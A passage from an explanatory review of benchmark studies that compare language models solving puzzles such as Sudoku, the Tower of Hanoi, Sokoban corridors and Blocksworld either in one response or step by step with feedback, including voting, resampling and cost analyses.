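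Qwen 3 32B also shows that the label "weaker" can be misleading. When the models had to give the full answer in one response, it scored 5.2% and the smaller Qwen 3 14B scored 12.6%. When they went step by step, the larger model rose to 10.6% and the smaller one fell to 10.2%. Kaesberg and colleagues think the larger model probably made more formatting errors in its one-response answers. If so, the two models have nearly equal skill, and the larger one improved because many of its complete answers had been malformed.

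Some of this pattern comes from the study's method, which ranks the models by their one-response scores and then measures the change from those same scores. A model that makes many formatting errors will look weak at first and then improve once the program prevents those errors.

The stepwise format did not make up for a lack of reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen 3 14B scored 1.2% in one response and 3.4% step by step, compared with 12.6% and 10.2% with reasoning on. Even with at most four directions to choose from, the right choice can depend on the whole remaining route. A redrawn board also doesn't help a model that can't read it. Qwen3-VL 32B, a version of the model that accepts images, solved 10.2% of the puzzles step by step from text and 2.8% with a picture of each position.

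### Why the two strongest models lost ground

GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo 3.1 did worse step by step, which formatting can't explain. Kaesberg and colleagues mainly blame narrowed attention. They argue that asking for one move focuses the model on that move and limits its planning of the whole path, even though the full grid stays in view. The path lengths are consistent with this. GPT-OSS averaged 19.8 steps per puzzle in one response and 14.7 step by step. Correct solutions get longer as the puzzles get harder, but the stepwise paths hardly did.

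If working step by step weakens planning ahead, it should do proportionally more harm on the hardest puzzles. GPT-OSS fits this prediction. On the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, it solved 86 puzzles in one response and 72 step by step, a loss of about a sixth. On the three hardest, it fell from 22 to eight, a loss of nearly two-thirds. OLMo shows the opposite pattern, falling from 68 to 43 on the easier puzzles and rising from 13 to 14 on the harder ones.

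Comparing types of rule doesn't show whether narrowed attention explains the losses either. If it does, solve rates should fall more on puzzles with rules about regions, which depend on the whole line, than on puzzles with local rules. As expected, GPT-OSS's solve rate fell by about a third on puzzles with coloured stones, which have a region rule, and by less than a quarter on those with dots or gaps, which have local rules. But it fell most, by 42%, on puzzles with triangles, whose rule concerns only the sides of a single cell. Narrowed attention remains a plausible explanation for GPT-OSS, but the evidence for it in OLMo is weak.

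The one complete transcript from Kaesberg and colleagues casts doubt on their further suggestion that long reasoning could cause trouble as the model's input grows. In it, GPT-OSS works out the entire five-move route before its first move. At the second move, it has to guess where the line began and works out the rules and a route again, apparently because it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. If every turn began like this, the input stayed short, and a growing context can't be the cause.

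The problem may instead be that the model loses its plan after every move. For example, one valid route might pass to the left of a group of stones and another to the right. A model that starts on the first route and then re-plans along the second may draw a line that breaks the rules. Keeping the plan in the model's input would test this directly.

The step-by-step format uses five times as many tokens as the one-response format, but it spreads them over about 15 moves. The model re-plans from scratch at each move, so each plan gets only about a third of the reasoning that the one-response format gives to the whole path. Some of that reasoning is wasted, since three of the five moves in the transcript had only one legal option and the model still reasoned about each of them.

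The last explanation is that GPT-OSS and OLMo had memorised solutions from their training data as complete answers and couldn't use them one move at a time. The results with undo count against this. The undo version requires the same reply as the plain stepwise version, one direction per turn, yet GPT-OSS lost another 5.8 points. If the one-move format had already made the memorised answers useless, allowing undo should not have lowered the score further. A program generates these puzzles at random, so researchers could settle the question by testing the models on new ones, where any advantage from memorisation would disappear.

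Allowing undo raised the share of puzzles in which GPT-OSS reached the exit from 85% to 94%, but lowered the share it solved from 16.0% to 10.2%. Among the lines that reached the exit, the share that obeyed all the rules fell from about 19% to 11%. GPT-OSS hardly used undo, taking a median of 1.2 steps per edge of its final path, compared with about 2.2 for Magistral. Kaesberg and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for confident answers and discourages them from revising.

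They explain the scores by arguing that being able to undo moves led models to cut their solutions back toward the shortest route. Taking the shortest route solves 6.4% of the puzzles, so scores below 6.4% should rise toward that level and scores above it should fall. Seven of the eight models' scores changed in the predicted direction, and the exception, Nemotron's, barely changed.

To undo a bad move in this test, a model has to detect the problem itself, because the program doesn't report whether any rules were broken until the line is finished. Tests that report each broken rule as it happens give the model more information for deciding when to undo.

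### Sudoku-Bench: one wrong digit ends the attempt

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 100 Sudoku puzzles, most of them variants with unusual extra rules, such as requiring the digits along an arrow to add up to the digit in its circle. Fifteen of the puzzles have a 4×4 grid, 15 a 6×6 grid and 70 a 9×9 grid. In the stepwise format, the model gives at least one digit per turn and then sees the updated board. Its input keeps the instructions and its five latest replies. The first wrong digit ends the attempt.

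This rule removes the main advantage of going step by step, because the model cannot correct a mistake. Feedback can only confirm that the digits so far are right. Several models did worse step by step, even though the format allows several digits per turn and a model could fill the whole grid in its first reply, just as it would in one response.

On the 4×4 puzzles, the models split almost evenly:

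- Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better step by step.
- OpenAI's o3-mini and four models from Alibaba's Qwen family did better in one response.
- GPT-4.1 scored the same both ways, and three models solved nothing in either format.

DeepSeek R1 solved 60% of the puzzles step by step and 40% in one response. Qwen3 30B had the widest gap in favor of one response, solving 6.7% step by step and 46.7% in one response. The ten models that solved anything completed a total of 60 puzzles step by step and 66 in one response. Without Qwen3 30B, both totals are 59.

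Qwen3 30B placed an average of 1.3 correct digits per 4×4 puzzle, including the one it completed, so most of its attempts ended before the third correct digit. Little history could have built up by then, so context accumulation is an unlikely cause of its failures. The more likely cause is the request for a partial answer, because a model can then stop at the first digit that looks right without solving the whole grid and checking every digit against the rest.

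No model solved any of the larger grids step by step. In a single response, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two 6×6 puzzles, and o3-mini solved one 6×6 puzzle and two 9×9 puzzles. Seely and colleagues did not complete the stepwise 9×9 tests for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of the cost. They write that feedback slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles, but their totals show no improvement.

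Sakana AI, which released the benchmark, described the hardest puzzles at launch as "utterly out of reach of today's strongest reasoning models". In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, led on the 9×9 puzzles, solving 18 of the 70 (25.7%). Current models can probably do much better, since GPT-5 is older than the GPT-6.1 model in GridProbe's Sokoban tests. A single score also can't show whether the gap between the formats has closed.

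### How much of this could be luck

On the 4×4 puzzles, DeepSeek R1's 60% against 40% is a difference of three puzzles, nine against six out of 15. Seely and colleagues ran each model only once per puzzle, and a second run could easily have changed three results.

A simple calculation shows which gaps could be luck. It counts only the puzzles that a model solves in one format and fails in the other, because the rest give no evidence about which format is better. If the format made no difference, the model would be equally likely to solve each counted puzzle in either format. The published totals don't include how many puzzles each model solved in both formats, so the table's figures are calculated as if there were none. This makes luck look as likely as possible, so the true figures are probably lower.

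| Model and test | Solved in one response | Solved stepwise | Highest chance of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ING-VP text | 24 of 300 | 7 of 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, ING-VP text | 13 of 300 | 10 of 300 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, ING-VP pictures | 1 of 300 | 10 of 300 | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, ING-VP text | 7 of 300 | 17 of 300 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Spatial-Gym | 108 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 5% |
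| OLMo 3.1 32B, Spatial-Gym | 81 of 500 | 57 of 500 | 5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, Spatial-Gym | 26 of 500 | 53 of 500 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, Sudoku-Bench 4×4 | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 61% |
| Qwen3 30B, Sudoku-Bench 4×4 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 7% |

Claude did better when it answered in one response, while GPT-4o on pictures and Qwen 3 32B did better step by step. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, so format makes a difference, and neither format is always better. The tests don't show that feedback or re-planning caused the gaps, because the prompts, the lists of legal moves and the rules for ending an attempt changed along with the format.

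The 4×4 results can't support even that much. With 15 puzzles, a gap between formats must reach six puzzles, or 40 points, before the probability of one that large arising by luck falls below 5%. Even then, the model must have solved every puzzle in its better format that it solved in its worse one. Qwen3 30B's gap is exactly six puzzles, but it is the largest among ten models, and luck alone could produce a gap that large in at least one of them up to half the time.

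Low scores also limit the evidence. Of the 108 puzzles GPT-OSS solved in one response, 86 were at the two easiest levels, so its overall gap between formats depends heavily on easy puzzles. Testing a model that could solve most of the set would give more weight to the harder levels, where GPT-OSS lost almost two thirds of its successes in the stepwise format and OLMo lost none.

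## Tests on puzzles with long solutions: the Tower of Hanoi and others

On a puzzle of eight moves, a model can fail for many reasons besides the length of the plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, length is the main difficulty, because extra disks lengthen the solution without changing the rules or the method. Moving n disks to another peg takes three stages:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg.
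2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Move the smaller disks on top of it.

The first and third stages are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the procedure is recursive, meaning it uses itself on a smaller case. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take 1,048,575.

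The Tower of Hanoi is famous, so its solution probably appears many times in models' training data. A test on it therefore measures how well a model carries out a long plan more than whether it can find one. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that models fail on long versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

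*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Each model wrote its complete list of moves in one response, and a simulator checked the list move by move. A Tower of Hanoi solution counted as correct if every move was legal and the disks ended on the right peg, even if it wasn't the shortest solution. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

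With its reasoning mode on, Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and on larger puzzles their solve rates fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for 12 or 13 disks at most. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the corrected version of the reply accepts that most models failed well before the limit. It argues that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model stopped listing moves and wrote, "to avoid making this too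 long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues responded that in eight-disk puzzles the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, so early errors are evidence against Lawsen's explanation. The program test shows that the models knew the procedure, but the computer carries out the moves when it runs the program.

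The early errors also don't fit the simplest model of error compounding, in which the chance of getting t moves right is pᵗ and the per-move accuracy p is the same at every puzzle size. An error rate that puts the first mistake around move 40 would also spoil about half of five-disk solutions, but Claude got nearly all of those right. It must therefore have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles, starting early in the solution. Random sampling of tokens isn't the main cause either. With sampling switched off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with sampling on.

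### Moving one disk, or a few, at a time

If long replies were the problem, asking for a few moves per turn should solve it. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time by calling a tool. After each call, the program returned the new state, and the input kept the full history of moves. For comparison, the same models wrote whole solutions in one response, on puzzles of up to eight disks.

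Both models collapsed at fewer disks when they worked step by step than when they wrote the whole plan in one response, even though the stepwise rules were more forgiving. The program blocked illegal moves in the stepwise test, whereas one illegal move invalidates a written plan.

The models looped through legal moves rather than breaking rules. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position made the same move again about 40% of the time. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices became less like both random play and the best play, which suggests that they were following fixed patterns rather than choosing moves at random.

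The feedback gave them little help in breaking these habits, because it showed where the disks were but not whether the last move had been a good one. Unlike a dead end in a maze, which is visible on the map, a wrong but legal move in the Tower of Hanoi produces a board that looks like any other half-finished puzzle. Eight disks have 3⁸, or 6,561, possible arrangements, and the shortest solution passes through only 256 of them. A model can always move back to that path once it notices that it has made a wrong move.

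The evidence is limited, however. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance could have decided some results. They also didn't vary the history, so their test can't separate the effect of moving one disk at a time from the effect of the growing input.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, p, per request, with each request starting from the position the previous moves had reached. The model had ten trials at each size from three to ten disks and failed consistently from around eight disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request on puzzles that were too hard for it. Since every request asked for only p moves, the length of the full answer can't easily explain that drop.

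This result weakens the claim that output length caused the collapse. It doesn't show whether going step by step helped or hurt, because Gemini never attempted the puzzles in one response. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead compared Gemini's results with success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which they estimated from Apple's published graphs.

They also had two copies of the model take turns in a dialogue. The pair did worse, and began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves. In most trials, the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Each copy had to infer the current state from its partner's latest moves, which may partly explain the decline.

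Gemini could carry out long plans on a different puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is present. Lawsen pointed out that Apple's tests had included sizes that have no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable ones, and Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. A long list of moves is evidently manageable when the pattern is this simple.

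### Why the middle can be harder than the start

Writing out the whole Hanoi solution from the start is a different task from choosing one move partway through. To find the next move on a half-finished board, a solver can work down from the largest disk. Suppose three disks have to end on peg C, and disk 3 (the largest) is on peg A, disk 2 on B and disk 1 on C. Disk 3 has to go to C, so the two smaller disks must both be on B first. Disk 2 is already there, so the next move takes disk 1 from C to B.

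That move takes a disk off the goal peg, so it looks like it undoes progress. With eight disks, the reasoning can take eight steps. A mistake at one step gives the wrong target for the next disk, and the error can carry through to the smallest disk.

A model that writes the solution from the start may be able to skip this reasoning. The three-disk solution moves the disks in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, and the four-disk solution repeats that order twice, with one move of disk 4 in between. The model can therefore extend a pattern it has just written. It may also have memorised whole solutions, which Su and colleagues suggest helps in the one-response format. After one wrong move in the stepwise format, the memorised sequence no longer matches the positions of the disks.

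This explanation is a conjecture, since neither re-test examined how the models chose their moves. One fact against it is that Su and colleagues' models had their earlier moves in the input, so they too could have extended the pattern, at least until the first mistake. A direct test would start models from positions on and off the standard path, with and without the earlier moves. If the models rely on memory of the standard solution, they should do much worse off the path.

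The puzzle can also be solved without recursion. The solver alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The board and the previous move determine the next move, so continuing from the middle is no harder than starting.

### A million moves chosen by vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put this simpler rule into every prompt and solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Each call contained the rule, the previous move and the current state, but no other history. The model returned one move and the resulting state, and the program passed both to the next call. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

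The state in each prompt was the model's own prediction, not feedback from an environment, so this was not stepwise interaction in the strict sense. If the model wrote down a new state incorrectly, the error would have carried over to every later call.

Voting prevented such errors. For each step, the program asked the model the same question repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was k = 3 votes ahead of every other. Most steps therefore needed only three votes.

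To see why this works, suppose each reply is correct with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A vote that the correct answer wins has k more correct replies than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong in that sequence of replies gives a vote that the wrong answer wins, and the first sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so

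P(correct answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With voting, the odds of a correct answer are the model's original odds raised to the power k. A model that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, and with k = 3 these become about 970,000 to 1. The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy per reply | No voting (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
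| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | 100% |

The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle ten times as long needs a slightly larger lead. But the pieces have to be small. If the model wrote 1,000 moves per reply at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be fully correct, and collecting enough matching answers would be very expensive.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong first reply doesn't make a second one more likely to be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues found this to be nearly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got a step wrong both times. But a few steps were much harder than the rest. At step 10,241, the model kept reading one stack upside down, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one, and the correct move needed 18 votes to win. To limit such cases, the program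 threw away any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

In tests on several models, accuracy per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, but Claude's evidently fell in Apple's one-response test. Adding disks therefore probably doesn't make each move harder in itself. The drop more plausibly comes from the text that builds up in a long reply and the difficulty of keeping track of one's place in the recursion.

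Su and colleagues also asked for one move at a time, with real feedback, and their models failed within eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a rule that needs no memory, left out the history, and took votes. These three changes could explain the difference, but their experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### When every vote repeats the same mistake

Pushkin and Abbe (2026), in *LEAD*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open-weight reasoning models the solution strategy and tested three ways of carrying it out:

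- The model writes the whole solution in one response.
- It writes as many steps as it can, and a fresh prompt then continues from the last state.
- It writes one step per call and sees only the current state.

In all three, the model had to write the new state after every move, and no environment corrected it. Models generally solved the longest puzzles when they gave one step per call, although GPT-5.2 sometimes did better with several steps per reply. One step per call also beat the version with fresh prompts, so the benefit doesn't come only from shorter input. A model did worse on a puzzle when it first had to solve a tiny version in the same response, so even a small amount of extra text could do harm.

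Pushkin and Abbe set o4-mini and GPT-5.2 to high reasoning effort for the single response and to low effort for the other two methods, so effort per reply doesn't explain the advantage of those two methods. Total computation might explain it, because many short calls add up. On a puzzle of 143 moves, o4-mini used about 315,000 tokens when it wrote one step per call.

That puzzle was Checkers Jumping, one of Apple's four. A row has n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them, and the two colours must swap sides. A piece may slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one piece of the other colour into it. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With one step per call, o4-mini failed beyond n = 11, even with voting.

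A few hard steps were the cause. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but from n = 12 a few had error rates above 50%. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If 40% of samples give the correct answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time.

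Pushkin and Abbe call this the no-recovery bottleneck. When a call includes only the current state, the model cannot detect that the state is wrong, so one bad step ruins the rest of the run, however reliable the model is elsewhere. In a typical error, o4-mini dropped one R from a long row of Rs when it copied the board, so every later call received a board with a piece missing.

The proposed remedy, also called LEAD, lets the model look a few steps ahead. The program first asks the model for the next step several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts that step. If they differ, it asks for sequences of eight steps, some starting from the current state and some from one or two steps earlier. It discards any sequence that contradicts the steps already taken and counts each of the others as a vote for the next step. It repeats this until one answer leads by three votes.

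This works because a step that is hard from one starting point can be easy from another. On a puzzle with n = 15, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. The table shows how often o4-mini solved whole puzzles.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One step per call, with voting | LEAD |
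|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

At n = 13, LEAD used about seven million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. Most of the benefit came from combining predictions with different starting points, and without it the solve rate at n = 13 fell to zero.

The bottleneck in these results arises because the model has to keep track of the board itself, so they aren't good evidence that one move at a time is too small a step. Pushkin and Abbe tested choosing a move and updating the board separately. They found that choosing the move was easier for o4-mini, and that its accuracy on whole steps closely followed its accuracy at updating the board. In stepwise interaction, the environment updates the board, so a missing R couldn't reach the next prompt. With real feedback, o4-mini would probably have got further without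 look-ahead, though Pushkin and Abbe didn't test this.

Feedback would help less in the Tower of Hanoi because most of o4-mini's errors there were wrong choices of move, which the environment would carry out. Most errors may have been of this kind because every disk has its own number and the board is easier to copy.

### Corridors that only require counting

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only efficient solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. They varied the corridor's length from 5 to 100 in steps of five and rotated each corridor to point in all four directions. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 120B had to write the exact sequence of moves in one response. Their accuracy declined when the solution needed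 more than about 25 to 30 moves.

The task has no choice of routes and no turns, so the player only has to count the cells in the drawing and write the right number of moves. Monti and colleagues attribute most failures to miscounting. They suggest that a small chance of error at each cell adds up, as in the pᵗ formula. That accounts for the general decline in accuracy, but not for GPT-5-mini's unexplained peak at a length of about 50.

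A separate experiment makes miscounting plausible. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a long row of the letter a. Every model counted reliably up to some length and then began to guess, often giving round numbers such as 500. This limit was far below the amount of text the model could accept and varied widely between models, with newer ones often counting further. Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model from Google, made its first error at 27 symbols. Extra reasoning helped little. By this account, the limit of 25 to 30 moves in SokoBench is specific to the three models tested, and newer ones may well manage longer corridors.

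Monti and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planning program. The model only had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and the program then found the moves. Accuracy improved modestly. Only seven of 320 attempts had errors in the formal language, but many of the failures came from descriptions that gave the corridor the wrong length, which the program could not correct.

Monti and colleagues didn't test the stepwise format. In that format, the model wouldn't need to count, because it could look at each new drawing and push again if the box had not arrived. A much higher score would not indicate better planning, since the plan is the same in both formats.

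## Tests in which the model can check its moves and try again

In puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, a new state doesn't always show whether the last move was good, so the model has to judge its own progress. A verifier can do part of this checking. For example, a report that a Sudoku row now contains two 5s identifies the broken rule and where to look for the mistake.

Even then, a program that checks only the rules of Sudoku can miss a wrong digit until a later one conflicts with it. A 5, for example, may be wrong even if there is no other 5 in its row, column or box. Catching every wrong digit immediately requires a program that compares each one with the solution, as in Sudoku-Bench, where the first wrong digit ended the attempt.

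A verifier also makes it worthwhile to try again. If a model solves a puzzle with probability s per attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At s = 20%, five attempts succeed 67% of the time, even if the model learns nothing from its failures. Making repeated independent attempts is called resampling, and it works just as well for whole plans. A stepwise test that allows retries should therefore also allow them in the one-response format. Otherwise, the measured benefit of feedback will include gains that come from extra attempts.

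### AutoPlanBench: explained errors against a single try

An early benchmark shows how large the gap can look without that precaution. Stein, Fišer and colleagues introduced AutoPlanBench in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023). It translates problems from PDDL, the standard formal language for planning, into English. In the 2025 version of the paper, they tested GPT-4o on 260 small tasks from 13 domains and 80 larger tasks from four of them. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over five runs.

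| Format | Small tasks (of 260) | Larger tasks (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 100 | 29 |
| Whole plan with written reasoning | 125 | 17 |
| One action at a time | 174 | 55 |
| One action at a time with written reasoning | 194 | 66 |

Going step by step helped much more than reasoning did. On the larger tasks, reasoning lowered the score for whole plans but raised it for single actions. A likely cause is that the model's account of the state becomes less accurate over a long plan, and only the stepwise format corrects it. Stein and colleagues also attribute the gain to the simulator tracking the state. In Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, each stepwise format solved 18 of the 20 tasks, while neither whole-plan format solved any.

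When the model chose an illegal action, the simulator also explained the problem, for example that a truck could not leave a location because it wasn't there. The model could then choose again, and it could take up to twice as many steps as a conventional planner's solution. When the model wrote the whole plan at once, one illegal action made the plan fail, and the model got no explanation or second try. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from the state, the explanations or the chance to continue.

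### Pencil Puzzle Bench: a checker that names the broken rule

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* gives models a more informative checker. Pencil puzzles are logic puzzles, like Sudoku, in which the player writes digits, shades cells or draws lines on a grid. The benchmark has 300 puzzles of 20 types, and each puzzle has exactly one solution. Its checker can examine a half-finished board and return a message such as "Loop crosses itself", along with the cells involved. The checker tests local rules, such as whether two shaded cells touch, before rules about the whole board.

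In both modes, the model gets the rules, a solved example and the puzzle. In agentic mode, it can also check and reset the board. If it stops too soon, the program replies "Not done yet, keep going!!" The model can enter many moves at once, so it can try one whole solution after another instead of going step by step.

On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20.2% in one response and 56.0% in agentic mode. That is a gain of 30 puzzles, far too many to be explained by luck. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, its reasoning mode, rose from 28.6% to 33.3%. That is a gain of four puzzles, and luck alone would produce a gap of that size at least one time in eight.

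The headline tables give different numbers because they compare one-response scores on all 300 puzzles with agentic scores on fewer puzzles. The agentic scores cover 84 puzzles for three leading models and only 30, from four varieties, for the rest. In those tables, GPT-5.2 gained 29 points instead of 36.

Without reasoning switched on, Opus 4.6 did better in agentic mode but GPT-5.2 did not. Opus 4.6 solved one of the 300 puzzles in a single response. On the 30 puzzles it tried both ways, it solved none in a single response and nine (30.0%) in agentic mode. GPT-5.2 also solved one of the 300 in a single response, but it solved none of the 30 in agentic mode, so access to a checker is not enough by itself.

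The amount of work each model did may explain the difference. An agentic attempt by Opus cost $10.89 on average, over 200 times as much as one of its one-response attempts, while an agentic attempt by GPT-5.2 without reasoning cost $0.61. Prices per token differ between companies, but Opus probably used the extra turns to do the reasoning it had skipped in its one-response answers. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* similarly suggests that repeated checking compensated for the missing reasoning mode. If so, the gain came from added computation as much as from feedback.

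The median agentic attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns. Many attempts ended because a request timed out or the provider's server returned an error, and the benchmark counts these as failures to solve the puzzle.

| Model and mode | Solved | Not solved | Ended by an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort, one response | 81 | 87 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort, agentic | 47 | 8 | 29 |
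| Opus 4.6 with thinking, one response | 82 | 207 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 with thinking, agentic | 28 | 23 | 33 |
| Opus 4.6 without thinking, agentic | 9 | 1 | 20 |

These errors distort the comparison in opposite directions for the two leading models. They ended 44% of GPT-5.2's one-response attempts, typically after two to three hours of reasoning, and 35% of its agentic ones. Splitting the work into many shorter requests may have helped GPT-5.2 partly by keeping each request under the server's time limit, which has nothing to do with planning. For Opus with thinking, errors ended 4% of one-response attempts and 39% of agentic ones, so they probably made its gain look smaller than it was.

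When attempts that ended in errors are excluded, GPT-5.2's solve rate rises from 48% to 85% and Opus's from 28% to 55%, so the two gains look much more similar. These rates overstate performance, because the attempts that ran longest were probably on the hardest puzzles, and the two modes still cover different puzzle sets. Even so, the rates suggest that Opus benefited more from the agentic mode than its 4.8-point gain implies.

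*Pencil Puzzle Bench* did not test whether GPT-5.2 could have done as well by writing several whole solutions for the same money. Its agentic attempts cost $9.74 on average and its one-response attempts $3.76, so the cost of one agentic attempt would have covered about 2.6 whole solutions. If every puzzle had the same 20.2% chance per attempt, which is the most favourable case for resampling, 2.6 attempts would solve about 44%. That is less than the 56.0% solved with agentic attempts, but the recorded costs omit the turns completed before an error. If the true cost was nearer that of four one-response attempts, resampling could have reached 59%.

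The extra cost looks smaller when measured per solved puzzle. GPT-5.2 cost about $14 per solved puzzle with a single response and about $17 in agentic mode. Opus with thinking cost about $12 and $19, respectively. The agentic figures are again too low because of the missing turns.

### Letting whole plans try again

Researchers had already found that resampling could account for gains that seemed to come from feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and Blocksworld planning. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, its scores generally fell, partly because it rejected correct answers. When a reliable verifier supplied the criticism, scores rose. They rose almost as much when the researchers removed the criticism and the record of earlier attempts, and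 sent the original prompt again until the verifier accepted an answer.

Those tests compared ways of revising a complete answer. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stepwise format with resampling. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 102 Blocksworld problems of increasing difficulty, with 180 seconds for each.

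In the one-response condition, the model wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the plan failed, the model got the original prompt again, with no record of the failure, until it succeeded or time ran out. In the stepwise condition, the model could use a simulator called PyPDDLEngine to list the legal actions, carry one out, see the new state, and return to the start if it judged that it was not making progress.

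Resampled whole plans solved 65 problems (63.7%) and stepwise simulation solved 68 (66.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance in a single run. Whole plans used about 45,000 tokens per solved problem and stepwise simulation used about 255,000, or 5.7 times as many. These totals include input tokens, and a model working step by step typically processes its history again at every turn, so the ratio overstates how much more text it generated.

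Retries made the one-response format competitive. Its solutions took a median of two attempts, so at most 32 of the 65 came on the first attempt. With only one try, it would have solved no more than 31% of the problems, and comparing single plans with stepwise simulation would have shown a gain of at least 35 percentage points for going step by step. GPT-5.2 gained about as much on *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, where it had only one try at a whole plan.

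Resampling stopped helping on problems that were beyond the model. It made a median of 15 attempts on the problems it failed to solve. Retries help only if the model has a reasonable chance of writing a correct plan in one piece, but stepwise interaction could in principle build a plan that the model would never write that way. The results contain slight evidence of this. On one of the hardest problems, the stepwise condition found a valid plan of 186 actions, while the resampled plans all failed. Another run might not repeat that success.

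In the stepwise format, the model also stopped before the time limit on six problems because it concluded that no solution existed. Whole-plan resampling solved four of those six. Two of the four were in a block of ten hard problems, of which the stepwise format solved 20% and whole-plan resampling 50%. Those two early stops account for most of the three-problem gap. A rule that kept the model working until the time limit, like the automatic reply in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, might have removed the gap.

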